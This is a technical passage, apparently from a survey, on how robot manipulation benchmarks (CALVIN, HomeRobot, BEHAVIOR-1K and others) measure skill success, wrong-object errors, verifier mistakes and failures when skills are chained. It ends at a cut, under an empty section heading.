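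The first step at which the check passes ends the instruction. The block has to be 5 centimetres up for only a thirtieth of a second, and no condition tests whether the grip is firm. If the block slips out just afterwards, the lift still counts and the next instruction starts with an empty gripper. (Momentary success causes similar trouble in the drawer and kitchen tasks of a later section.)

Lifting the blue block does not count, because the rule specifies the red one. The first policy that Mees and colleagues tested sometimes made this kind of mistake, carrying out the right movement on the wrong colour. But if the robot picks up the blue block, drops it and lifts the red one within its 12 seconds, the attempt still counts as an ordinary success.

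The program does not penalise changes to other objects. A robot that sweeps two blocks aside while opening the drawer gets the same credit as one that touches only the handle. Such a side effect lowers the score only if it interferes with a later instruction in the same chain. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) criticises robot benchmarks in general for measuring task performance without testing safety, such as whether the robot avoids damage.

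Under some of the rules, a robot can also fail after doing what it was told. The placing rule requires the robot to have been touching exactly one thing when the instruction began. If the robot lifts a block out of the drawer and its gripper is still brushing the drawer's side when the lift passes, the saved starting state shows two contacts, and no later movement can make the placing check succeed. The pushing rule requires the block to still be touching everything it touched at the start, apart from the robot, so the check can fail when the robot pushes a block clear of another block it was touching.

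### The same subtask, started fresh and started in a chain

CALVIN also tests each task in isolation. It sets the simulator to the first state of a recorded demonstration and gives the policy the matching instruction, ten times for each of the 34 tasks. In D→D, a version of the first policy with a camera on its gripper succeeded in 51.8% of these attempts. In the chains, it completed the first instruction only 34.4% of the time, although no earlier skill had disturbed anything.

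The arm's starting position probably explains much of that gap. The demonstrations with written instructions are 64-frame clips, about two seconds long, that end with the task complete. If the isolated test uses clips of the same length, its attempts begin with the arm close to the right object, whereas the chains begin from the neutral position. Mees and colleagues observed that performance depended heavily on where the arm started. The two tests also use different mixes of tasks, so the arm's position may not explain the whole gap.

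Success usually falls further within a chain. The conditional success rates below are each published share divided by the one before it. The first row is the original policy in D→D with only a fixed camera. The second is MDT, a 2024 policy, with figures from *Long-VLA* (2025).

| Policy | 1st instruction | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 48.9% | 26.4% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
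| MDT | 93.3% | 88.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 83.9% |

The original policy's last two rates come from only a few chains, so MDT's figures are more informative. If MDT had kept its success rate on the first instruction for all five, it would have completed 71% of chains, but it completed 51.1%.

Later instructions may be harder, so this decline does not prove that hand-offs are to blame. *Long-VLA* therefore tested individual tasks in two settings. In the independent setting, each task started from a state like those in the training data. In the continuous setting, the robot carried out the tasks one after another, so each started from the state the previous one had left. Success on the same tasks was lower in the continuous setting. The paper attributes this to state mismatch, in which the previous task leaves the arm and objects in positions that were rare or absent in training.

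The comparison keeps the policy, the instruction and the success check the same and changes the starting state. This makes it good evidence that a skill's success rate depends on what ran before it, and that harder instructions are not the only cause of the decline along a chain.

In CALVIN's continuous setting, a skill may fail because the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, a block is in an awkward place, or an open drawer changes what the cameras see. All of these change at once, so the score can't separate their effects. The setting also mixes states that are merely unfamiliar with states that make the task harder for any policy, such as a block wedged against the drawer.

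*Long-VLA* also tested deliberate changes to the scene. After a real robot had completed two steps of a task that involved sorting blocks into a bowl, the researchers moved the next object, changed the lighting and added distracting objects. They made similar changes in a kitchen-cleaning task. Success on the next step fell by about 50% for MDT, while the researchers' own policy still succeeded about 80% of the time. A changed scene can therefore cause failures even after the earlier steps have gone well. But dropping a block in a bowl does not change the lighting, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary hand-offs.

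The researchers' policy reduces the mismatch by relying on the fixed camera while the arm approaches an object and on the gripper's camera while the arm handles it. An early version, which gave MDT a separate network for the approach, raised the share of completed chains from 51.1% to 54.2%. All five shares published for that version are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the researchers ran only 24 chains, so few that a difference of three points could easily be luck.

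### Scores in 2025 and 2026

At best, the first policy completed an average of about 0.65 of the five instructions. *Beyond Which* (2026) compares much newer models on CALVIN and on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that varies the objects, positions and instructions of an older set of robot tasks.

| Model | Year published | CALVIN average length | LIBERO-PRO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 2024 | 3.27 | 47.6% |
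| π0 | 2025 | 3.84 | 45.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | 4.10 | 23.3% |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 4.31 | 53.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 2026 | 4.42 | 46.1% |
| X-VLA | 2026 | 4.43 | 44.8% |
| W³H-VLA | 2026 | 4.46 | 62.2% |

In *EquiVLA* (2026), a method that helps a model handle rotated scenes raised the ABCD→D average from 3.45 to 4.03 and the share of complete chains from 48.5% to 64.3%. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists 4.75 as the highest score for ABC→D, though such lists often combine results from different setups.

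Small differences between these scores mean little. If failures are independent, an average of about 4.46 over 1,000 chains has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the three models published in 2026 are effectively tied. The training set-up can matter more than the method. *CounterAlign* (2026) reports 3.93 for π0.5 with ordinary imitation learning on ABC→D and 4.03 with its own training method, both below the 4.31 in the table.

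An average of 4.46 corresponds to a success rate of about 96.2% per instruction, again assuming that failures are independent and the rate is the same at every step. Such a policy would complete all five instructions in 82% of chains. Without these assumptions, that share could be anywhere from 46% to 89%. For an average of 4.75, the rate per instruction would be 98.3% under the same assumptions, and the share of complete chains could be anywhere from 75% to 95% without them.

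Even these rates are too low for long jobs unless the robot can recover from failures. At 96.2% per instruction, a robot would complete 20 instructions in a row about 46% of the time, and at 98.3%, about 71% of the time. *Long-VLA* extended the benchmark to ten instructions, and its policy averaged 8.24 of 10 on ABCD→D, compared with 6.04 for the best of the three other systems. That average corresponds to about 96.4% per instruction, so the policy would complete all ten about 70% of the time.

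A high score is still evidence that a policy handles hand-offs between skills, because the robot has to start four of the five instructions from states it produced itself. A test of isolated skills never requires this. A policy that averages 4.46 out of five must cope with most of the arm positions and moved blocks that its own skills leave behind.

That evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. *CounterAlign* describes CALVIN as a test of known tasks with known kinds of objects in a new setting, and calculates that it provides about 41,800 training steps per task, roughly six times as many as LIBERO. The LIBERO-PRO results suggest that reliability on CALVIN does not carry over well to other conditions. X-VLA scores far higher than OpenVLA on CALVIN but slightly lower on LIBERO-PRO. OpenVLA-OFT scores a respectable 4.10 on CALVIN but succeeds less than a quarter of the time on LIBERO-PRO.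 The two benchmarks differ in many ways besides LIBERO-PRO's variations, so this comparison cannot show which change the models fail to handle.

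## Robots that pick up the wrong object

In the CALVIN benchmark, a robot told to lift the red block gets no credit for lifting the blue one, because the simulator tracks the identity of each block. A robot in a real kitchen has to identify objects from its camera images, and so does any success check that runs on the robot. If the skill and the check misidentify an object in the same way, the robot picks up the wrong one and the planner records a success.

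### Why a skill grasps the wrong thing

Many robots rely on a detector, software that finds and labels the objects in camera images. If the detector labels a glass as a cup, a robot told to fetch a cup will pick up the glass, even if its grasping skill works perfectly. The detector can also mislabel the destination. *UniTeam* (Melnik, Büttner and colleagues, 2023) shows a simulated home in which the detector labelled part of the floor as a table. The robot would have put a knife there if the team had not added a filter that rejects furniture at floor level.

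Robots controlled by a single network, like those tested on CALVIN, have no separate detector, and the network may learn to rely mostly on the images. If the robot grasped a cable in every training demonstration, the network could imitate the demonstrations without using the instructions. If the robot is later told to fetch a spoon that lies beside a cable, it may reach for the cable instead.

The planner can also cause the mistake by using a name that fits several objects, as with Quartey's "red book". To prevent this, the planner has to pass on something that identifies a single object, such as its position, because a better detector can't fix an ambiguous name.

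### What a success check has to identify

Suppose a drawer holds a blue cup, a white cup and a glass, and the planner's target is the blue cup. In 100 attempts, the robot picks up the blue cup 60 times, the white cup 15 times, the glass 15 times and nothing 10 times. The last column of the table shows how often the robot ends up with the blue cup if it puts back any object that fails the check and tries once more with the same odds.

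| Success check | Attempts that pass | Wrong object among them | Blue cup after one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds something | 90 | 30 | 66 |
| The gripper holds a cup | 75 | 15 | 75 |
| The gripper holds the blue cup | 60 | 0 | 84 |

Under the weakest check, the measured success rate is 90% for a skill that does its job 60% of the time. The robot also ends up with the fewest blue cups under this check, because it retries only when its gripper is empty. Checking the object's category rules out the glass but still counts the white cup as a success.

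These figures assume that the check recognises cups reliably. If the robot took the glass because its detector labelled it as a cup, a check that uses the same detector will probably repeat the mistake. The category check would then pass 90 attempts, as many as the check for holding anything. A check is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the skill, for example by using another camera angle or another model.

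If the drawer held two identical blue cups, even the strictest check in the table could accept the wrong cup. A simulator can give every object its own number, but a real robot would have to keep track of where each cup was.

### HomeRobot: hand-written and learned skills

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) compares hand-written and learned skills on a task that depends heavily on recognising objects. A wheeled robot with one arm enters an unfamiliar home and receives an instruction such as "move the cup from the chair to the table". Its planner calls the skills in a fixed order: find the object, pick it up, find the destination and place the object there. DETIC, a detector that can search for objects by name, labels the camera images.

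The benchmark measures success by category, so any cup that starts on a chair counts, as does any table. That fits the instruction, but a high score wouldn't show that the robot could fetch one particular cup. The simulator also makes picking easy. If the object is in view and within 80 centimetres of the robot's hand, the simulator moves it into the gripper.

The hand-written skills use motion planning and simple rules, while the learned ones were trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested both kinds with DETIC's labels and with perfect labels from the simulator. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot completed each stage and all the earlier ones.

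| Skills | Labels | Found object | Picked it up | Found destination | Placed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Perfect | 54.1% | 48.5% | 31.5% | 5.1% |
| Learned | Perfect | 66.6% | 61.1% | 50.9% | 14.8% |
| Hand-written | DETIC | 28.7% | 15.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Learned | DETIC | 21.7% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.4% |

With perfect labels, the learned skills did better at every stage. Most of their advantage came from two skills, placing the object and moving close to look at it before picking it up. When the researchers combined these two skills with hand-written navigation, the robot completed 13.2% of episodes.

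With DETIC, learned navigation lost its advantage, and hand-written navigation found more objects. Yenamandra and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written method's map, which combines labels from many images, so one wrong label has less effect. The learned skills had also been trained on perfect labels, so their training included none of DETIC's mistakes. The learned skill for approaching and looking at the object took about 26 steps with perfect labels and 101 with DETIC.

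During training, that skill lost reward whenever it centred the camera on the wrong object. The penalty teaches the robot to look at whichever object has the right label, so if DETIC gives that label to the wrong object, the robot will centre the camera on it.

The researchers call perception one of the main causes of failure but do not say what share of failures it caused, though the table allows an estimate. The learned skills failed in 99.6% of episodes with DETIC and 85.2% with perfect labels, so perfect labels would have prevented about 14% of the failures. At the first stage alone, the failure rate fell from 78.3% to 33.4%, or by about 57%. For the hand-written skills, the reductions were 5% overall and 36% at the first stage. Perfect labels prevent few failures overall because most of the additional episodes that get past the first stage fail later, often during placing.

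In a real apartment, where the robot had to grasp objects properly, the two systems did about equally well. Each made 20 attempts and found the object in 14. The hand-written system then picked up the object in 7 attempts and completed the task in 3, while the learned system picked it up in 9 and completed the task in 4. Both used the same hand-written grasping routine, so these results provide little evidence about whether learning improves grasping.

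### Judging success without perfect labels

*HomeRobot* became the basis of a competition later in 2023. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team, UniTeam, completed 10.8% of the simulated episodes. The runner-up completed 3.2%, the hand-written baseline 0.8% and the learned baseline none. On a real robot, the learned baseline succeeded in two of three runs and UniTeam in one of three, which is far too few runs to rank them.

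UniTeam kept DETIC and mostly improved the hand-written skills. The baselines ran each skill once, whether or not the previous one had worked. UniTeam's robot checked whether it had picked up the object and went back to searching if it hadn't.

The team also adjusted how confident DETIC had to be before the robot accepted a label. A high threshold made the robot overlook objects, while a low one made it mistake other furniture for its destination more often. UniTeam therefore used a lower threshold for objects than for destinations. This helped, but DETIC sometimes assigned very high confidence to wrong destinations, and no threshold can remove those without also removing correct ones.

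Melnik and colleagues found that failure to recognise the object or the furniture was the root cause of most unsuccessful episodes. This is compatible with the estimate of 14% or less from the *HomeRobot* results, because an episode in which recognition fails first might have failed later anyway.

Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey (2024), in *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report*, say that a sensor showed directly whether their robot had picked up the object, but that success was hard to judge for navigation and placing. The robot therefore repeated the search and the pick until the sensor showed that the pick had succeeded, but did not repeat the later skills in this way.

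A robot has trouble judging whether it has reached the right place because it usually has to rely on the same labels that guided it there. If its detector mislabels a bench as a table and the robot drives to it, the detector will probably confirm that it has arrived at a table. To judge whether it has placed an object successfully, the robot has to recognise the furniture and tell whether the object will stay there. Checking a pick with the gripper sensor avoids both problems, but on a real robot the sensor would show only that the gripper held something, not which object it was.

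Kuzma and colleagues examined 32 failures in which the baseline had reached the placing stage:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The object did not come to rest safely | 8 |
| The robot missed the furniture | 7 |
| The simulator had no label for the furniture | 5 |
| The arm blocked the camera | 5 |
| The detector mislabelled the furniture | 3 |
| The placing skill never started | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 |

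Mislabelled furniture accounts for only 3 of the 32 episodes, but recognition errors had already ended many other episodes at earlier stages. In five cases, the success check was probably at fault, because the simulator could not give credit for unlabelled furniture. UniTeam had a similar problem with an unlabelled bathroom sink.

Kuzma and colleagues gained more from improving object recognition than from improving placing. Combining DETIC with a detector they had retrained on 50,000 images of simulated homes raised overall success on their validation tests from 0.8% to 4.0%. Retraining the placing skill then raised it to 5.2%.

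### Reaching for the right object and completing the task

An overall success rate does not distinguish between choosing the wrong object and mishandling the right one. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these mistakes in 50 simulated tasks, most of which involved putting one object on another. They recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it ever grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. They call the first measure intention, though it records only where the gripper went.

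The table gives results for π0, one of the vision-language-action models in the CALVIN comparison, after Fang and colleagues trained it further on a large set of robot demonstrations. Some scenes contain an object that the robot could confuse with the target, such as an orange next to a box of orange juice.

| Tasks | Approached correct object | Grasped it | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simple tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
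| With distracting objects | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Requiring common sense | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Requiring common sense, with distracting objects | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Average over all types of task | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |

On average, the robot failed in 69.6% of runs. Assuming that every completed task included a grasp and every grasp included an approach, the gripper never came near the correct object in about 22% of the failures. In another 43%, it came near the object but never grasped it, and in the remaining 34% or so, the robot grasped the object but did not finish the task. Improving the grasp would therefore help more often than improving the choice of object.

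When a task required common sense and the scene contained distracting objects, the gripper never came near the correct object in 68% of failures, so better grasping alone could do little to prevent them. This pattern is not visible in the average across all tasks because the robot usually chose the right object in the other types of task.

The intention score probably overstates how often the robot chose correctly. The gripper needs to be close to the right object in only one frame, so a robot told to pick up the juice also gets credit if it passes the juice on its way to the orange.

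### Wrong objects in cluttered scenes

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in crowded simulated rooms. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object surrounded by others. The best of the five general-purpose models succeeded 18% of the time. Success rates with five or more objects near the target were less than half those with none.

The researchers watched 611 attempts by three of the models and assigned each attempt one outcome:

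| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched no object that it could grasp | 177 | 29% |
| Touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| Tried for the right object but hit another on the way | 26 | 4% |
| Touched the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26% |
| Success | 92 | 15% |

Contact with the wrong object was about as common as a failed grasp of the right one, and it accounted for almost all of the drop in success between sparse and crowded scenes. The category includes both picking up the wrong object and only brushing against it, so we can't tell how many of the 157 attempts would have passed a check that only requires the robot to be holding something. All of them fail the benchmark's own check, which requires the named object to rise while touching the gripper.

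A real robot has no simulator to detect which object has risen, so Guru and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could judge the attempts. They gave each model eight images from the attempt and an earlier image in which a red box marked the target, then asked it to choose among the same five outcomes.

| Judge | Attempts called successes | Real successes among them | Implied success rate |
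|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92 | 92 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 193 | 77 | 31.6% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 21 | 12 | 3.4% |

A planner that used Gemini 3.1 as its success check would rate the skill as twice as reliable as it is, while one that used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would rate it as almost useless. Gemini 3.1 misclassified only 10 of the 157 wrong-object attempts as successes, compared with 74 of the 159 failed grasps. A gripper sensor can detect an empty gripper but can't identify the object in a full one, so combining the sensor with the model would probably work better than using either alone. However, the red box helped the judges, and a robot would have to get that help from its own detector.

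A robot can also fail by picking up the right object by the wrong part. In another task, the robot had to pick up a hot pan by its handle, or hold a mug so that it could easily be handed to someone. The models succeeded nearly twice as often when the researchers accepted any grip. Adding "by the handle" to the instruction made little difference, which suggests that the models mostly ignored those words.

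Training data may explain much of this. All five models had trained on DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations. In a sample of 396 demonstrations, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target, and the instructions almost never specified where to grip. The models also tended to fail in the same scenes. Three of them all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their failures were independent. Swapping one model for another after a failure may therefore help less than their individual success rates suggest.

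### What remains after the robot chooses correctly

Choosing the right object can make a robot's skill succeed more often. In one of Guru and colleagues' tests, two upside-down mugs fall onto a surface, and the robot must lift the one that covers a ball. A grasping skill succeeded 17.3% of the time when it picked a mug at random, and 28.2% of the time when a vision-language model that had seen the ball pointed to a mug.

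A random choice is right half the time, so the grasping skill must work about 34.6% of the time when aimed at the correct mug. Dividing the 28.2% success rate by 34.6% suggests that the vision-language model pointed to the correct mug in about 82% of attempts. Perfect pointing would raise success only to about 35%, so further improvement would have to come from grasping.

*VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) corrected a real robot arm's choice of object without retraining the model that controlled it. The researchers had trained that model, π0.5, on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag. They then put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and told the robot which one to bag.

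Their method starts from a recording of one successful run with a cable. A vision-language model selects distances that matter at each stage, such as the distance from the gripper to the cable. It then finds the named object in the new scene and gives it the cable's role. Before the robot moves, the method predicts how the planned movements would change those distances and calculates

L = ½ × the sum of w × (d − d*)² over all the selected distances and time steps,

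where d is the predicted distance, d* is the distance in the recording and w is the weight of that distance. It adjusts the movements to make L smaller, which pulls the gripper towards the named object.

| Result in 24 trials | Original policy | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the named object | 13 | 23 |
| Bagged the named object | 8 | 15 |
| Share bagged after going for the right object | 62% | 65% |

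Steering improved the robot's results almost entirely by helping it choose the right object. Grasps of the wrong object accounted for 11 of the original policy's 16 failures, but only one of the nine failures with steering. Once the robot had gone for the right object, it was hardly any better at bagging it than before.

The original policy's mistakes only partly fit the idea of a habit from training. When told to take the spoon, it went for the cable half the time, but when told to take the cable, it went for the cable in only three of eight trials. When told to take the banana, it picked the right object in seven of eight. Both the instruction and the look of the objects had some effect on its choice.

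A second study varied only the position of the cable. The original policy failed in 31 of 48 trials, and each time the robot reached the cable but never closed its gripper on it. Steering reduced these missed grasps to 13 and raised successes from 17 to 26. The improvement came at positions moderately far from those in training, where successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 27. At the farthest positions, the robot failed all 12 trials with or without steering.

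Some missed grasps therefore come from poor aim, which steering can improve, but steering does not teach the robot how to close its fingers on an unfamiliar object or keep hold of it. In both studies, objects dropped on the way to the bag made up a larger share of the remaining failures when steering was used. Better demonstrations of grasping and carrying would address those drops more directly.

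Steering also depends on recognising the objects correctly. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that gave the robot a changed goal, steering raised success from 26.3% to 40.8% with perfect labels from the simulator. With labels from a real detector, success was 24.8%, slightly worse than without steering. Where the original policy already did well, steering lowered success even with perfect labels, from 83.0% to 65.8% with changed objects and from 92.3% to 75.0% with reworded instructions. A planner would do better to steer only when the policy is likely to choose the wrong object.

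Retrying does not eliminate all failures. In tests of *UniManip* (2026), a system that checks each step and retries if it fails, failed grasps were still the most common problem, occurring in 16% of all trials. Retrying could not fix persistent recognition errors or help when an object was beyond the arm's reach.

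## BEHAVIOR-1K: the same skills tested alone and in sequence

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, such as turning on a radio or packing a lunch box. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) based the activities on a survey of people's needs. The benchmark has 50 scenes, including houses, shops and offices, and more than 1,900 categories of objects.

Each activity has a list of goals that the simulator can test, and the benchmark's main score, Q, is the share of goals that are true when the run ends:

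Q = goals satisfied at the end / all goals.

In one kitchen task, the robot must put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. If it leaves the door open, Q is 0.75, but the run does not count as a full success.

Yearly competitions use part of the benchmark. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 50 tasks, which took 6.6 minutes each on average. The winner completed 12.4% of its hidden test runs, with an average Q of 0.26, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. This low result could mean that the robot's skills were poor, or that good skills failed when run in sequence.

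### An agent that checks each skill

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (July 2026), Rui, Zuo and colleagues tested the same skills alone and in sequence. They trained several copies of π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the CALVIN comparison, each for one group of skills, such as navigating, grasping, or opening and closing doors.

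An agent calls each skill by naming it and the objects involved, and by setting a time limit and a postcondition, a sentence describing what should be true afterwards. Most skills get 800 simulator steps, or about 27 seconds. The skills can't reliably detect when they are done, so the agent decides. Every 200 steps, it sends the postcondition and images from the robot's head and wrist cameras to a verifier, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the verifier answers yes with a confidence above 0.6, the agent moves on. Otherwise the skill keeps running until its time is up or the agent changes the plan.

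To turn on the radio, the robot has to drive to it, pick it up and press its button. At the first check, the verifier detected no radio close to the camera and returned "no" with a confidence of 0.8, along with a suggestion to search for it. The agent chose a new navigation goal and the robot reached the radio. The first grasp didn't close, so the agent called the grasping skill again, and then the pressing skill. The run took five skill attempts, two of which failed, and 72 seconds of simulated time.

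### Isolated success rates

To test each skill alone, the researchers restored the simulator to the point in a human demonstration just before the skill began. The verifier judged each attempt, and people reviewed its decisions. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Skill | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to an object | 27 of 35 | 77% | 60–90% |
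| Pick up | 28 of 29 | 97% | 82–99.9% |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 | 85% | 55–98% |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 | 100% | 59–100% |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 | 67% | 22–96% |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 | 88% | 47–99.7% |

A confidence interval shows which true success rates are compatible with the result. Suppose placing on a surface really works with probability p. Six successes in six independent attempts then have probability p⁶. The lower end of the exact interval is the value at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

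p⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.54.

A skill that fails almost half the time could therefore produce this perfect record. The lower end of the interval would exceed 90% only after 36 successes in a row.

### Success in complete tasks

The researchers then let the agent attempt ten complete tasks, three times each. A person watched the videos and scored progress as the share of steps in a reference plan that the robot completed. Progress averaged 19.5% over the thirty runs, and task averages ranged from 50% for the radio task to zero for hiding Easter eggs. The rate of full success was close to zero. In the round of ten runs that the researchers analysed in detail, the agent completed only the radio task.

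Some of that loss is ordinary compounding. To put one object in a container, the robot must navigate, pick up, navigate again and place. Multiplying the isolated rates gives

0.771 × 0.966 × 0.771 × 0.846 ≈ 0.49.

So even if hand-offs between skills caused no extra failures, the robot would put away one object only about half the time without retries. This estimate is rough because the samples are small, with a 95% range of about 30% to 75%.

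The reference plan for picking up trash has 12 steps, which is consistent with three rounds of these four skills. If so, the success rates measured for each skill alone predict that the agent would finish the whole task 11% of the time (0.486³) and complete 4.4 steps (37%) on average. The published average and spread imply that the three actual runs completed three, three and two steps.

Three runs is a small sample. Even if each skill succeeded as often as it did alone, all three runs would fail within the first four steps about 14% of the time. But that figure is for one try per step, and the agent could try again. With two equally good tries at each step, the figure falls to about 0.2%. Compounding alone is therefore an unlikely explanation if the isolated rates are roughly right and a second try is as good as the first.

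### Three causes of failure

In the round that they analysed in detail, Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed skill attempts by cause, using the verifier's stated reasons.

| Cause | What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The gripper reached the object but did not grasp or hold it | 31 |
| Control | The robot reached a handle, switch or button but did not move it | 15 |
| Control | The robot put the object in the wrong position | 12 |
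| Finding the target | The object was out of view, or the robot went to the wrong one | 37 |
| Readiness | Navigation stopped too far away for the next skill | 35 |

Only the last row, 27% of the failures, directly describes a robot in the wrong place for its next skill. The researchers argue that the other failures also come from chaining, because the same skills work when started from saved demonstration states. The grasping results support their view, since grasping failed once in 29 isolated attempts but 31 times in ten complete runs. However, a robot stuck in one bad position can fail the same grasp several times, so the 31 failures are not all independent.

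Some objects are also hard to grasp for reasons unrelated to hand-offs. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the 2025 competition winner. Failed grasps occurred in more tasks than any other error, mostly because the robot had no clear way to grip the object. For example, the robot has to push a book lying flat on a table to the edge before gripping it.

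### A stricter check on navigation

Rui and colleagues first counted navigation as successful if the robot reached the target's general area. They then required the target to be within arm's reach and reran the same ten tasks with the same skills.

| Result | Target area reached | Target within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Average Q | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Navigation attempts | 74 | 99 |
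| Readiness failures | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find the target | 31 | 37 |
| Control failures | 61 | 58 |

The stricter check found 12 more readiness failures and led to 25 more navigation attempts. The radio task, which had failed under the looser check, also succeeded. In that task, the robot could work the button only after the agent had made it drive closer.

A stricter check will fail more attempts even if the robot performs the same, so the 12 additional failures don't show that its performance changed. The gain in average Q comes entirely from the radio task. Each task was run only once in each setting, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* warns that the simulator can give different results when the same policy repeats the same task. The radio run therefore illustrates how a readiness check can help, but is too little evidence to estimate how often it will.

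Control failures barely changed. Moving the robot closer makes a grasp more likely to succeed, but the grasping skill still has to close the gripper on the object.

### Checking readiness for the next skill

The arm's-reach rule applies to every navigation call, whatever comes next. Rui and colleagues propose a more specific test. Let C be the postcondition of the skill that has just run and R the readiness condition of the next one. The agent should advance only if the current camera images o satisfy both:

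advance if C(o) and R(o).

The readiness condition comes from a short list of templates, one for each type of skill:

| Next skill | What must hold before it starts |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The object is visible and the gripper can reach it |
| Open a door | The handle or edge is visible and within reach |
| Close a door | The door is open, and its handle or edge is visible and within reach |
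| Press a button | The button is visible and within reach |
| Place in a container | The robot holds the object, can reach the container and has a plausible way in |
| Navigate | Nothing further |

Each template depends only on the next skill and its objects, so engineers do not have to write a separate rule for every pair of skills. The same template covers picking up a can or a shoe because the agent fills in the object's name.

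The researchers have not tested this proposal, only approximated it through the wording of the navigation postcondition. A readiness check also can't make a skill work from more positions. If the robot cannot reach a suitable one, the agent will keep navigating until it runs out of time. The researchers say this was already the usual problem, and in those cases there was no premature hand-off for a check to prevent.

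### Errors in the verifier

The verifier, a model that judges whether a skill succeeded, can reject a skill that worked or accept one that failed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions without seeing its answers. Of the 21 reported failures that both could judge and agreed on, 20 were real. The exact 95% confidence interval is 76% to 99.9%, so most reported failures are probably real.

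This audit gives little information about false successes. In the detailed round, the agent recorded 232 skill attempts, of which 100 passed and 132 failed. If one failure verdict in 21 is wrong, about six of the rejected attempts actually worked. The true success rate is then about 46% if all 100 accepted attempts also worked, or about 31% if a third of them failed, and the audit of failures would look the same either way.

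Individual task records suggest that false successes were common. In one wood-carrying run, the agent counted 15 of 16 attempts as successes and ended the run as finished, but Q was zero. The average and spread of the progress scores imply that the human annotator credited no more than two of the 13 steps in any of the three wood-carrying runs. The agent also counted nine successes while hiding Easter eggs, a task in which the annotator credited no steps.

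Across the ten tasks, the annotator credited only about 18 steps per round on average, while the agent counted 100 successes in the detailed round. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the agent can count several successful attempts at one step and the annotator gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference. Even so, gaps this large make the agent's own success counts hard to trust. The wood-carrying run also had only ten verifier calls, so at least some of its 15 successes apparently had no check of their own.

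Repeated checking can make false successes more likely, because a single yes is enough to advance. Suppose a skill never works and the verifier wrongly accepts it 10% of the time. With four independent checks in an 800-step attempt, the chance of at least one wrong yes is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Requiring two yeses in a row would reduce this to about 3% if the errors were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because a model that misreads one image will probably misread a similar image seven seconds later.

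These errors also weaken the comparison between isolated and chained performance. People reviewed the isolated results, a person scored progress from video, and the simulator checked for full success. The same skill attempt could pass one test and fail another. One way to fix this is to use the simulator's exact goals for every test and change only the starting state.

### Changing only the starting state

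In *ManiUnit*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested individual BEHAVIOR-1K skills. They restored a state from a demonstration, gave the robot the matching instruction and tested it under three conditions: from the original state, with its base moved, and with some arm or torso joints in different positions. They checked that the skill's preconditions were still met. For example, a robot about to place an object had to be holding it. A trial counted as a success only if the simulator's goal stayed satisfied for ten consecutive frames.

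On a test of seven types of skill, π0.5 succeeded 80.0% of the time from the original states. Moving the base lowered this to 65.8%, and changing the joints lowered it to 53.0%. Three other models lost about 60% to 80% of their original success rate when the joints changed.

This is much stronger evidence that starting states matter than the July comparison was. It also shows a limit of readiness templates. A robot can hold the right object near the right container and still fail because its arm starts in an unfamiliar pose.

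The changes were artificial, so the results don't show how often real chains produce such poses. The tests also moved only the robot, but a real hand-off between skills can change the robot and the objects together. When Wei and colleagues moved the target in separate tests of picking up, the best model's success rate fell from 91.4% to 74.3%.

The narrow training data offer a plausible explanation. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge*, a page by the 2025 winners, points out that the competition's demonstrations contain only successes and no examples of recovery. A robot trained on them rarely sees the awkward positions that its own mistakes produce. (The section on furniture assembly covers ways of training skills on such states.)

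### Isolated skills can also be weak

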